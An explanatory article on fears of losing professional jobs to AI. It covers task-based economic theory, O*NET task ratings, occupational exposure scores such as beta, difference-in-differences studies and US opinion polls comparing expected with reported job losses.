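# Fear of losing professional jobs to AI, and what studies of occupational exposure show

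## Background: tasks, occupations and what exposure means

Occupational exposure to artificial intelligence (AI) is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up or do. Researchers estimate it by judging, for each task in a job, whether a person with an AI system could finish it much faster and at least as well. In *AI and jobs* (2025), a review that compares many of these measures, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues found that scores tend to be higher in better-paid occupations. The old worry about machines taking jobs has therefore spread to lawyers, accountants and software developers.

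The worry is mostly about generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that produce text, code, images or other content on request. Most of them run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to continue and respond to text by training on enormous amounts of it. Many can now also use a web browser or office software and carry out multi-step tasks under a person's direction.

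### Work as a bundle of tasks

Economists have long known that firms buying computers also employed more graduates. To explain this, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, treated every job as a series of tasks, such as doing a sum or sorting out a discrepancy. They called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Computers took over routine tasks from bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators, but they complemented workers in problem-solving and complicated communication. For example, a lawyer with a good search tool does better legal research and is worth more to the firm.

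The theory fitted American data from 1960 to 1998. Rapidly computerising industries and occupations reduced routine work and added nonroutine cognitive work. The model explained 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers after 1970, and almost half of that effect came from changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same name.

On this view, firms give each task to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine, but they still need all the tasks done. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give the example of a car factory, where welding the chassis is no substitute for installing the brakes. People therefore keep the tasks that machines do badly or too expensively, and the job survives in a different form. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) called the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect. They argued that the creation of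 new tasks in which people have the advantage counteracts it. App developers and drone pilots, for example, do work that did not exist a few decades ago.

Machines have seldom eliminated a whole occupation. James Bessen, who directs a technology policy programme at Boston University, tracked the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census up to 2010. According to TIME's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away*, he attributed only one disappearance largely to automation, that of the elevator operator. But an occupation can lose most of its workers and still stay on the census list. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Foreign trade explains part of that fall, but much of it came from technology and changing demand.

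Generative AI can also do some tasks that Autor and colleagues classed as nonroutine. One of their examples was deciphering the handwriting on a personal cheque, since nobody could write down the rules for doing it. Current AI systems do not need such rules because they learn patterns from very large numbers of examples. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that the split between routine and nonroutine work no longer shows which cognitive tasks are safe.

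### O*NET, the list of tasks

To score tasks, American researchers mostly use O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database of some 900 occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Its *Task Statements* file has 18,838 entries, each attached to one occupation. *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* has fourteen, including preparing affidavits, searching public records for the facts of a case, summarising records and filing pleadings with court clerks. Paralegals also meet clients, organise exhibits for trial, manage the attorneys' calendars and call on witnesses to testify. An LLM could plainly help with the first four of these tasks, but it is much less obvious what it would do for the last four.

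Workers and occupational experts rate the tasks for relevance, importance and frequency. A task counts as "core" if at least 67 percent of respondents find it relevant and its mean importance is at least 3 on a five-point scale; the rest are "supplemental". The database is updated in parts. According to O*NET's *What's New?*, the August 2026 release brought new task ratings for 205 occupations and left the other ratings unchanged. O*NET records how often people do a task, but not how many hours it takes them. *Across the Atlantic*, by Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, infers each task's share of the working day from the frequency answers, which is a reasonable way to estimate what O*NET doesn't measure.

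### Exposure, use, displacement and unemployment

Public debate tends to confuse exposure to AI with displacement, adoption and wage changes. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) observe that people commonly take exposure to mean the risk of displacement, although it need not bring worse outcomes for workers. They define it as the working time that current technology could save. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, also distinguish exposure from displacement, actual adoption and wage forecasts. The most used exposure score, beta, is based on tasks that AI could cut to half the time at equal quality.

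If an AI system could halve the time a paralegal spends summarising case records, that task is exposed, even if no one at the firm has ever used a chatbot.

A firm may hold back from using AI on exposed tasks because it fears a breach of client confidentiality or an invented citation, or because linking the software to its files costs too much. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models this as a comparison of costs in which the firm adds a penalty for the risk of errors, legal trouble and damage to its reputation, so it can keep an employee even when an AI system would be cheaper to run. American adults under 65 spent between 4.1 and 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, well below what the exposure scores would allow, according to survey figures in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results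 on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026).

Displacement happens when a worker loses a job because a machine now does the work. A law firm displaces a paralegal if it has software write the summaries the paralegal used to write, and then dismisses the paralegal. If the firm instead has the paralegal spend the freed hours on trial preparation, it has reassigned a task without displacing anyone.

Unemployment covers everyone without a job who is looking for one, for whatever reason, including graduates whom no firm has yet hired. It does not include a displaced paralegal who starts another job the following Monday, or one who gives up and retires. Many economic models assume that displaced workers move straight into other work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider this a weakness, since real workers face periods without a job and have skills that do not match the vacancies.

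A firm can also shrink an occupation by not replacing people who leave, which neither word describes well. Nobody loses a job, but there are fewer jobs to get, and this hurts people looking for their first job most. Human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in dismissals, according to a 2026 analysis from SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research.

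How people use AI also matters. In automating use, a person hands the task over: the paralegal asks for an affidavit, glances at it and files it. In complementary use, which some researchers call augmentation, the paralegal writes the affidavit and asks the AI to look for gaps. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a report from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, includes this distinction in its measure of observed exposure, which draws on records of what people use AI for. The measure multiplies each task by a factor between one half and one, which is higher the more people hand the task over. This weighting reflects a sensible guess that handing work over threatens jobs more than getting help with it, but the guess may be wrong. If help from AI lets one paralegal do the work of two, the firm may want fewer paralegals. If software takes over a tedious chore,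 the firm may be able to serve clients it used to turn away.

### Why exposure does not settle the direction

Which of these happens depends largely on how customers respond to a lower price. Suppose 100 people in a firm produce 1,000 contracts a month, and AI halves the time they need for tasks that make up half of their work. The other half takes as long as before, so each contract now needs 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 of the former labour. If the price also falls by 25 percent, customers order more contracts. The size of the increase depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases grow when the price falls by one percent.

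| Elasticity of demand | Contracts sold | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (customers buy no more) | 1,000 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 1,155 | 87 |
| 1 | 1,333 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,778 | 133 |

Employment in the example equals 0.75 raised to the power (1 − elasticity). It falls by about 13 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, does not change at 1, and rises by a third at 2. The job's exposure is the same in all three cases, so exposure alone does not show whether employment will rise or fall, or by how much.

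The arithmetic comes from a model in Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*. Competition drives the price down to the wage divided by output per worker, so a one percent rise in productivity changes employment by the price elasticity of demand minus one, in percent. Bessen used the model to explain why mills and steelworks hired for decades while productivity rose rapidly, then shed workers for decades while it kept rising. Output per worker in American cotton textiles grew nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers. Cloth was expensive at first, and many people wanted more than they could afford. Once most of them had enough, the elasticity fell below one, so further price cuts sold little extra cloth and each gain in productivity reduced employment.

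Task ratings cannot show whether legal drafting or software resembles cloth in 1820 or cloth in 1980. Imas and Shukla (2026), in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, add a second variable, the number of tasks in a job. Someone with a dozen different tasks can spend the hours freed by automation on the others, which someone with only one or two tasks cannot do. Imas and Shukla therefore worry more about trucking and warehousing than most commentators do.

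The example makes some generous assumptions. If the firm keeps the saving as profit, the price does not change and 75 workers are enough whatever the elasticity. The example also assumes that AI makes workers faster, and the dividing line at an elasticity of one depends on that. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI systems apply for whole positions in competition with people. With an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment still rose by 7.2 percentage points, and about three-fifths of the lost jobs came from reduced hiring and the rest from layoffs. The rise was 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 points at 8. AI did about a third of the work in all of these cases, but firms put it into new positions when they could expand and used it in place of people when they could not. These simulated results are not a guide to actual unemployment, but they suggest that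 demand may have to respond quite strongly to protect jobs from AI that can fill a whole position.

### Comparing exposed and less exposed workers

Theory doesn't settle whether AI raises or lowers employment, so economists look at employment data, where they have to separate the effect of AI from other changes in the labour market. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a more exposed group with the change in a less exposed group over the same period. The less exposed group stands in for what would have happened to the more exposed group without AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so Bagnoli and colleagues, like others in the field, treat October 2022 as the last month of the "before" period. Many studies first sort occupations into quintiles, from the least to the most exposed fifth.

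The figures below are invented. They show employment as an index, with October 2022 set to 100, and give two histories for the more exposed group.

| Occupations | October 2020 | October 2022 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less exposed | 98 | 100 | 102 |
| More exposed, history A | 98 | 100 | 94 |
| More exposed, history B | 102 | 100 | 94 |

In both histories, the more exposed group loses 6 points after October 2022 and the less exposed group gains 2, so the difference-in-differences is −8. In history A, the two groups grew at the same rate until ChatGPT was released and then diverged, as one would expect if AI were the cause. In history B, the more exposed group had already fallen behind by 4 points over the two years before, which is called a pre-trend. If the gap had kept widening at that pace, it would have grown by another 4 points without AI, so AI could explain at most half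 of the −8.

Pre-trends also appear in real data. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better. Even without a pre-trend, another shock could distort the estimate by hitting exposed occupations at the same time as ChatGPT's release. The method also gives only a relative figure. The answer would still be −8 if the exposed group had stayed at 100 while the other grew to 108, with neither group shrinking.

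Results also depend on where the employment figures come from. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering millions of individual workers at tens of thousands of firms. The sample is large enough to study narrow groups, such as 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But the records cover only firms that use ADP's services, and they don't show whether a person who leaves such a firm goes to another job, university or unemployment.

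Interviewers for the Current Population Survey (CPS), the US government's monthly household survey, ask a sample of households who is working, who is looking for work and what job each person does. The sample represents the whole population, including people without jobs. But it is far smaller than the ADP data, as Brookings notes, so dividing it by age and exposure leaves few respondents in each group, and the estimates swing from month to month. A survey study that finds no clear decline in exposed occupations may be too imprecise to detect one. According to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, such a result can still be compatible with substantial displacement at the hours of AI use that Americans report.

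## Opinion surveys: who expects job losses, and how that compares with losses reported

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but far fewer expect to lose their own. These findings are compatible because the percentages depend heavily on whose jobs pollsters ask about and whether they ask about worries or predictions.

### Jobs in the country

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, surveyed 3,488 US adults between June 22 and 28, 2026. It asked whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States "over the next 20 years", and respondents could also say they were not sure (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71 percent expected fewer jobs and 5 percent expected more. In August 2024,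 64 percent expected fewer and 5 percent expected more. The seven-point rise in the share expecting fewer jobs is larger than the margin of error, which was under two points.

Other polls have found similar majorities. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79 percent of adults in a 2026 survey with Bentley University expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70 percent expected fewer job opportunities, up from 56 percent eleven months earlier. Oddly, more people expected losses within ten years in Gallup's survey than within twenty in Pew's. The choice of answers may partly explain this, because Pew let people say they were not sure, and 14 percent did. Of the rest, 83 percent expected fewer jobs.

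Americans are gloomier about AI than people in some other countries. University of Melbourne researchers surveyed 47,000 adults in 47 countries in 2025. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), 74 percent of those surveyed in Nigeria and 69 percent in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent in the United States. The question covered every kind of benefit and risk, so the answers don't show how many Nigerians expect fewer jobs.

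Experts are more divided than the public. McClain and Park note that many experts warn that AI threatens jobs, while others argue that it creates them. Among the public, people who expect fewer jobs outnumber those who expect more by fourteen to one. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) attributes some of the pessimism to alarming headlines and predictions of mass job loss. That explanation is plausible, but none of these polls tested it.

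### One's own job

Since 2017, Gallup has asked workers whether they worry that their jobs will become obsolete because of technology. Interviewers read out a list of misfortunes, including this one, and ask whether the worker is worried about each "happening to you, personally, in the near future" (Gallup, 2023). *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported in September that 27 percent worried about their jobs becoming obsolete, up seven points in a year.

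Gallup telephoned 1,200 adults in August, of whom only 507 had jobs (Gallup, 2026). It gave a margin of error of up to five points for a similar number of workers in 2023, so a seven-point change from one year to the next is only slightly more than chance could produce. The evidence for the longer rise is much stronger. The share was 13 percent in 2017, when the wording was a little broader ("obsolete or unnecessary"), 15 percent in 2021 and 22 percent in 2023.

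Gallup asked about technology, not AI specifically, so some of the 27 percent may have had warehouse robots in mind. Quinnipiac asked about AI by name, and 30 percent of employed people were very or somewhat concerned that it could make their jobs obsolete, according to eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*. In the same March survey, 70 percent expected fewer job opportunities, so differences between pollsters cannot explain the gap.

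Reuters and the pollster Ipsos asked a question that falls between the two. In June 2026 they surveyed 4,531 adults, and 53 percent feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, while 37 percent did not, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). Many households have more than one worker, which by itself raises the number. If people had an independent 30 percent chance of worrying about each of two jobs, 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51 percent would worry about at least one. In August 2025, Reuters and Ipsos had asked about AI putting "people out of work permanently", without mentioning the household, and 71 percent were concerned, according to Ticong's *71% of Americans Say AI Could 'Put People Out of Work Permanently'* (2025).

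The numbers drop again when pollsters ask what people think will happen. In another Gallup survey, from February 2026, about 18 percent of workers thought technology was likely to eliminate their jobs within five years, up from 15 percent in 2025, according to LatestLY (2026). The share was lower still in Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), a June poll for a progressive advocacy group, in which 1,309 employed people chose among five descriptions of AI's effect on their own jobs. Six percent chose "AI will replace my job", while 34 percent expected AI to improve their work and another 34 percent expected no effect.

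| Source | What people expected or feared | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup with Bentley University, 2026 | Fewer US jobs within 10 years | 79% |
| McClain and Park, June 2026 | Fewer US jobs within 20 years | 71% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Fewer job opportunities | 70% |
| Reuters, June 2026 | Self or a household member out of work | 53% |
| eWeek, on Quinnipiac's poll, March 2026 | AI making own job obsolete (employed people) | 30% |
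| Saad, August 2026 | Technology making own job obsolete (workers) | 27% |
| LatestLY, on Gallup's poll, February 2026 | Own job likely to go within 5 years (workers) | 18% |
| Ipsos, June 2026 | "AI will replace my job" (employed people) | 6% |

The answers in such a table can be consistent. If everyone believed that AI would eliminate one job in ten over twenty years, they would all expect fewer jobs, but most could still reasonably expect to keep their own. A worker who sees a 10 percent chance of dismissal has good reason to worry, but would be unlikely to choose "AI will replace my job" from a list. The general questions also cover jobs that firms never create.

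Question design can also widen the gap. In the Ipsos poll, 67 percent of the whole sample thought that AI would make work worse "by eliminating jobs and putting greater pressure on workers". The only other option was that AI would improve work, so someone who feared the pressure but expected no job losses would probably have chosen the same answer.

*What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of 6,224 people, used separate indexes to measure the threat respondents saw to their own jobs and to society. Workers with a status-driven view of work were highly concerned about their own jobs and less concerned about society.

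### Education and age

Before ChatGPT, workers without a degree worried about technology far more than graduates did. In 2021, 8 percent of college-educated workers told Gallup that they feared their jobs would become obsolete, compared with about 24 percent of other workers. By August 2023 the share had risen to 20 percent among graduates and hardly changed among the others, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*. In 2026 the figures were 29 percent for graduates and 25 percent for the rest, according to a news agency report in Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026). In a sample of about 500 workers, a difference of four points could easily be chance, so although graduates have caught up, it isn't clear that they now worry more than other workers.

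Worry varied by education and income in Gallup's 2023 poll. Among workers with a high school education or less, 32 percent were worried, compared with 16 percent of those with some college, although the high school group included only 78 people. In households earning under $50,000, 36 percent of workers were worried, compared with 17 percent in households earning $100,000 or more. Exposure scores tend to rise with pay, so in 2023 the most worried workers were generally not the ones with the highest scores.

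Graduates also see more to gain. In Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), nearly half of workers with a college degree expected AI to help them and improve their jobs, compared with one in five of those with a high school education or less. In the Reuters poll on households, the fear varied little by education, age or gender. It varied more by party, with 61 percent of Democrats worried and 47 percent of Republicans.

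Younger workers worry more than older ones about their own jobs. In Gallup's 2026 poll, more than a third of workers aged 18 to 44 worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, compared with one in five of those aged 45 and over. Younger workers may worry more because they have decades of work ahead of them and less seniority to protect them, though Gallup's question didn't cover reasons. On jobs in general, Pew found that the share of adults under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026, bringing it about level with the share among people aged 30 to 64. People over 65 were less pessimistic, at 63 percent.

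### Workers' own estimates of the risk

In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked American workers to estimate the probability that they would "lose [their] job due to generative AI in the next two years". They asked for a number because a person who is "worried" may have a 5 percent chance in mind or a 60 percent chance. The average answer was 20 percent, with 25 percent among people who used generative AI at work and 18 percent among those who did not.

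The study covers 25,146 respondents in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026, but far fewer of them answered this question. Hartley and colleagues left it out of the first wave, and in the next four they asked it only of people who used AI at work. They put it to everyone who had heard of generative AI only in March 2026, so the figure for non-users and the overall average depend on that single wave. Answers also varied widely. About 53 percent of non-users and 40 percent of users put the risk below 5 percent, while 10 percent of users put it above one half. The typical non-user sees almost no risk, and a minority with much higher estimates raises the average.

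The paper gives several baselines for judging whether 20 percent is high. The clearest is the share of workers who lose a job for any reason within one year, which was 16 percent in the Survey of Income and Program Participation, a US government household survey. Workers' expectations were similar in 2024, when they told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that they had a 13 percent chance of losing their jobs within twelve months. If 16 percent of workers lost a job each year, and losing one in the first year did not affect the chance of losing one in the second, the share over two years would be 1 − 0.84 × 0.84 = 29 percent. On that basis, workers think the risk from AI alone is about two-thirds of the normal risk from all causes. Hartley and colleagues write in their conclusion that the 20 percent slightly exceeds the two-year rate for all causes, which could be true only if largely the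 same people lost jobs in both years.

Workers in occupations with higher beta scores, which indicate greater exposure to AI, put their probability of job loss at 21 percent on average, compared with 16 percent for workers in less exposed occupations. Among people who use AI at work, those who use it ten more hours a week give a probability 3.2 percentage points higher, even when Hartley and colleagues compare people of similar age, education, race and gender in the same broad occupational group.

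Fear also varies with what workers use AI for. The researchers split AI users at the median level of fear. In the less fearful half, 48.5 percent used AI for writing, compared with 33.9 percent in the more fearful half. The more fearful half used it more for technology design (18.9 against 12.9 percent), programming (16.9 against 12.8) and mathematics (14.3 against 10.1). Hartley and colleagues infer that workers learn from experience what AI can replace. Someone who drafts emails with AI works faster, while a programmer who watches it write working code sees it doing a programmer's work.

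Some cases in the same paper don't fit this explanation well. Lawyers and secretaries are both among the occupations that use AI for writing most often, yet the lawyers who used it put their risk at 10.9 percent and the secretaries at 27.7 percent. These figures come from only 69 lawyers and 26 secretaries, but they suggest that the perceived risk depends on how much of the job is writing, and perhaps on how easily the employer could do without the person. The link with hours could also arise because firms planning to cut staff press them to use AI more.

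### Whether the fears have come true

Hartley and colleagues then looked for actual losses with a difference-in-differences design. They did not divide occupations into two groups but gave each of 85 occupational groups a "dose" of AI equal to its beta score, and estimated this equation:

outcome = occupation constant + month constant + b × (exposure × after) + error

The occupation constant absorbs permanent differences between occupations, such as accountants and roofers, and the month constant absorbs changes that affect every occupation at once. "After" equals 1 from December 2022 and 0 before, so b measures how much more the outcome changed in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. One outcome was online job postings, up to February 2025. The others were the monthly rates at which employed people became unemployed or left the labour force, taken from the Current Population Survey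 up to November 2025.

The researchers converted exposure into the level of AI adoption it predicts, to make the results easier to read. Each extra ten points of predicted adoption went with a 2.7 percent relative fall in postings (standard error 2.7). The monthly rate of moving from work into unemployment, normally about 1.1 percent, rose by 0.14 points (standard error 0.12). Neither result is statistically distinguishable from zero, nor is the result for leaving the labour force. The layoff data also showed no pre-trend.

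Hartley and colleagues' claim to rule out anything close to the displacement people fear seems too strong for layoffs. The upper end of their confidence interval is a rise in the monthly layoff rate of 0.37 points, about a third of its normal level, for every ten points of predicted adoption. Over two years that would add up to nearly nine extra layoffs per hundred workers. More exposed workers rated their risk of losing their jobs over the same period only five points higher than less exposed workers did, so the estimate is too imprecise to exclude a difference as large as the one workers expect.

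In one alternative test, the researchers replaced the beta score with Anthropic's measure of observed exposure and found a significant fall in postings, of about 11 percent for every ten points of predicted adoption. Layoffs still did not change significantly. Hartley and colleagues discount the fall in postings because Anthropic's score draws on records of actual use, and firms already under pressure to cut labour costs may be the most eager to adopt AI. The objection is fair, but a score based on use may also be better at identifying the occupations where AI has changed the work. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

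The paper leaves open whether workers are correctly foreseeing losses that have not yet arrived or misreading their own experience of a technology that changes jobs more than it replaces them. The workers could still be right, because the job-postings data stop more than a year before the survey wave that put the question to non-users, and the two years those respondents had in mind run until March 2028. But exposure alone does not determine whether an employer will cut a job, and workers who see the technology up close are probably better judges of what it can do than of what their firms will decide.

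### Losses that workers report

Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had the polling company YouGov ask 1,250 employed Americans how AI had already affected their jobs. The survey ran from July 30 to August 4, 2026. *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* (Dixon, 2026) reports that about 3 percent said yes and 95 percent said no when asked whether they had lost a job due to AI since 2023, "such as AI's automation of your previous job's tasks". Roughly 6 percent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9 percent credited AI with a promotion or advancement. Dixon, who describes himself as a pessimist about AI, was surprised that so few had lost jobs.

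Workers expect job losses to AI at more than ten times the rate that Dixon's respondents report. Their average estimate of 20 percent over two years comes to about 10 percent a year, while the reported 3 percent over about three and a half years is a little under 1 percent a year. But Dixon's survey leaves out everyone who was out of work at the time, including anyone who lost a job to AI and had not found another. It also relies on workers knowing why they lost a job, and they may blame AI for a dismissal that had other causes or not realise that AI contributed to a reorganisation.

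Gallup asked people who were out of work after a layoff to describe the main reason for it in their own words. In the first quarter of 2026, only 1 percent cited AI or automation (James and Pendell, 2026, *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*). Many cited restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role, any of which could have involved a decision about AI. An open question probably produces fewer mentions of AI than one that suggests it, as Dixon's did.

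In a poll by Axios and Generation Lab, about 27 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. This is much higher than Dixon's result but doesn't contradict it, because respondents were also counting people they knew. If 3 percent of workers have lost a job to AI, a person who knows ten workers has a 1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26 percent chance of knowing at least one who has.

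James and Pendell also found that 62 percent of laid-off workers had used AI once a year or less, compared with 50 percent of people still in work. The difference remained after Gallup accounted for age, education and industry. Yet in the study by Hartley and colleagues, the heaviest users were the most afraid. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether using AI protects workers or is simply more common in jobs that employers want to keep.

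## Task ratings: which occupations AI could speed up

Gallup's polls show that graduates became much more worried about their jobs between 2021 and August 2023. In March 2023, researchers from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and the University of Pennsylvania published *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which estimated how much language models could speed up each American occupation. Jobs that require a degree scored well above average. The paper introduced the beta score, and the journal *Science* published a version of it in 2024. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) complain that policy studies keep using the scores but often leave out the limitations that Eloundou, Manning and colleagues listed.

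### Building the beta score

Eloundou and colleagues started from an edition of O*NET with 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. Their test was whether an LLM could halve the time at equal quality, which meant that the person who receives the work would not notice, or would not care, that an LLM had helped. Raters put each task into one of four classes:

- E0, no exposure: an LLM saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
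- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot such as ChatGPT can at least halve the time by itself.
- E2, exposure with extra software: a chatbot alone cannot halve the time, but developers could build software on top of it that would.
- E3, exposure with images: as in E2, but the software would also have to handle images.

The researchers admit that the 50 percent threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters would find it easy to interpret, and they set it fairly high because they guessed real savings would be smaller than the estimates. A task that AI could shorten by a third has no obvious class and presumably ends up in E0.

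The researchers used the scheme to rate tasks that clearly require strength or dexterity, and contractors experienced in judging the output of OpenAI's models rated most of the rest. An early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, separately rated every task from nearly the same instructions.

The contractors knew a lot about LLMs, but they mostly did not know which occupation they were rating, because they judged general activities that O*NET attaches to many tasks. For example, "execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier cashing cheques for patrons and an online merchant emailing customers a confirmation, though a chatbot is far more useful for the email. The researchers gathered extra ratings for individual tasks where the raters disagreed strongly.

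Eloundou and colleagues give a task one point for E1, half a point for E2 or E3, and nothing for E0. E2 and E3 tasks get only half a point because a firm would have to invest in the extra software first. An occupation's beta score is the weighted average of its tasks' points. They also report alpha, which gives credit only to E1 tasks, and zeta, which gives full credit to E1, E2 and E3.

A hypothetical lawyer spends 40 percent of the time drafting, 30 percent searching the firm's files and 30 percent in court. A chatbot alone can speed up the drafting, but it cannot search the files until someone connects it to them, so the searching belongs in E2.

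| Work | Share of the job | Class | Points in alpha | Points in beta | Points in zeta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 40% | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Searching the firm's files | 30% | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Attending court | 30% | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occupation score | | | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The lawyer's beta is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.55, which does not mean that AI could do 55 percent of the job. If AI cuts the time for exposed work exactly in half and court appearances take as long as before, a chatbot alone saves the lawyer 20 percent of the working week, and one linked to the firm's files saves 35 percent.

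O*NET does not record working time, so Eloundou and colleagues count tasks and give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. Suppose O*NET listed the same job as four drafting tasks, three searching tasks and three court tasks. If all ten were core tasks, beta would still be 0.55. If O*NET classed the three court tasks as supplemental, beta would rise to 11/17, or about 0.65, even though the lawyer's week had not changed. The researchers also tried weighting tasks by O*NET's importance ratings, which did not significantly change their overall findings. They concede that leaving out importance produces some odd results, such as a fairly high score for barbers.

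### What the 80 percent and 19 percent figures mean

The human raters put about 15 percent of all tasks in E1. Including E2 and E3 raises the share to 47 percent in the human ratings and 56 percent in GPT-4's. The average occupation has a beta of 0.30 according to the human raters and 0.34 according to GPT-4.

The paper's best-known figures combine these scores with employment data. About 80 percent of American workers are in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent are in occupations with at least half exposed.

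Ten percent of tasks is a low threshold. If all tasks took equally long, halving the time for a tenth of them would save two hours in a 40-hour week.

The 19 percent figure is harder to interpret because the 50 percent threshold was applied to beta, which mixes two kinds of exposure. An occupation reaches a beta of 0.5 if a chatbot alone could halve the time for half of its tasks. It also reaches 0.5 if a chatbot alone could not do this for any of its tasks but extra software could make it possible for all of them. According to the human ratings, 3 percent of workers are in occupations where a chatbot alone could halve the time for more than half of the tasks. If all the extra software existed, the share would be 49 percent. The 19 percent figure therefore depends on the decision to count tasks that need extra software at half value.

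Neither figure is a forecast of job losses, and Eloundou and colleagues do not predict when firms will develop or adopt the software. They also had the models of early 2023 in mind. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5 models, and the researchers treated the ability to process images as an additional capability. Chatbots have since gained many such abilities, so some tasks rated E2 in 2023 would no longer need special software.

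### Abilities, patents and benchmarks

Other researchers have measured exposure without asking how long tasks take. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, worked from abilities. O*NET describes each occupation by 52 of them, ranging from oral comprehension and inductive reasoning to arm-hand steadiness, and records how prevalent and how important each one is in the job. In earlier work, the three researchers had collected ratings from people online of how closely each ability is related to ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation and language modelling. For the 2023 version they kept the ratings for language modelling and gave the other nine applications a weight of zero. The score of an occupation is a weighted average over its abilities:

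occupation score = sum of (ability's exposure × prevalence × importance) ÷ sum of (prevalence × importance)

For example, suppose a job needs only two abilities, written comprehension with an exposure of 0.9 and arm-hand steadiness with an exposure of 0.1. If written comprehension has three times the weight of steadiness, the score is (3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.7. If the weights are reversed, the score is 0.3. The published scores use a standardised scale on which zero is roughly average and manual jobs have negative values.

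Telemarketers have the highest language-modelling score, 1.93, followed by university teachers of English, foreign languages and history. Felten and colleagues point out that AI could prompt a telemarketer during a call or make the call itself, and their measure does not distinguish between the two. The language-modelling scores have a correlation of 0.98 with the original scores, which counted all ten AI applications equally. Since changing the type of AI hardly changed the ranking, the method probably captures mainly the difference between mental and physical work.

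In 2020, before ChatGPT was released, Michael Webb used patents to measure how exposed occupations are to AI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that he searched for patents with terms such as "neural network" and extracted verb-noun pairs from their titles, for example "diagnose" and "disease". He then looked for the same pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. An occupation scores high if many of its important tasks share pairs with AI patents. Patents describe inventions that someone has already developed, so the measure depends less on opinions about what AI might do. But matching word pairs can miss their context, and the results differ greatly from those of the later measures. Marine engineers, water-treatment operators, astronomers and physicists all receive the top score of 100.

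The European Commission's research centre has built a measure of occupations' exposure to AI from benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (Casas, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2026) links 352 benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities, the abilities to 108 work tasks, and the tasks to 127 groups of occupations. From 2008 to 2024, exposure in Europe grew exponentially in all occupational categories, because nearly every job involves some information processing and problem solving. It remained higher in skilled occupations than in elementary ones such as cleaning.

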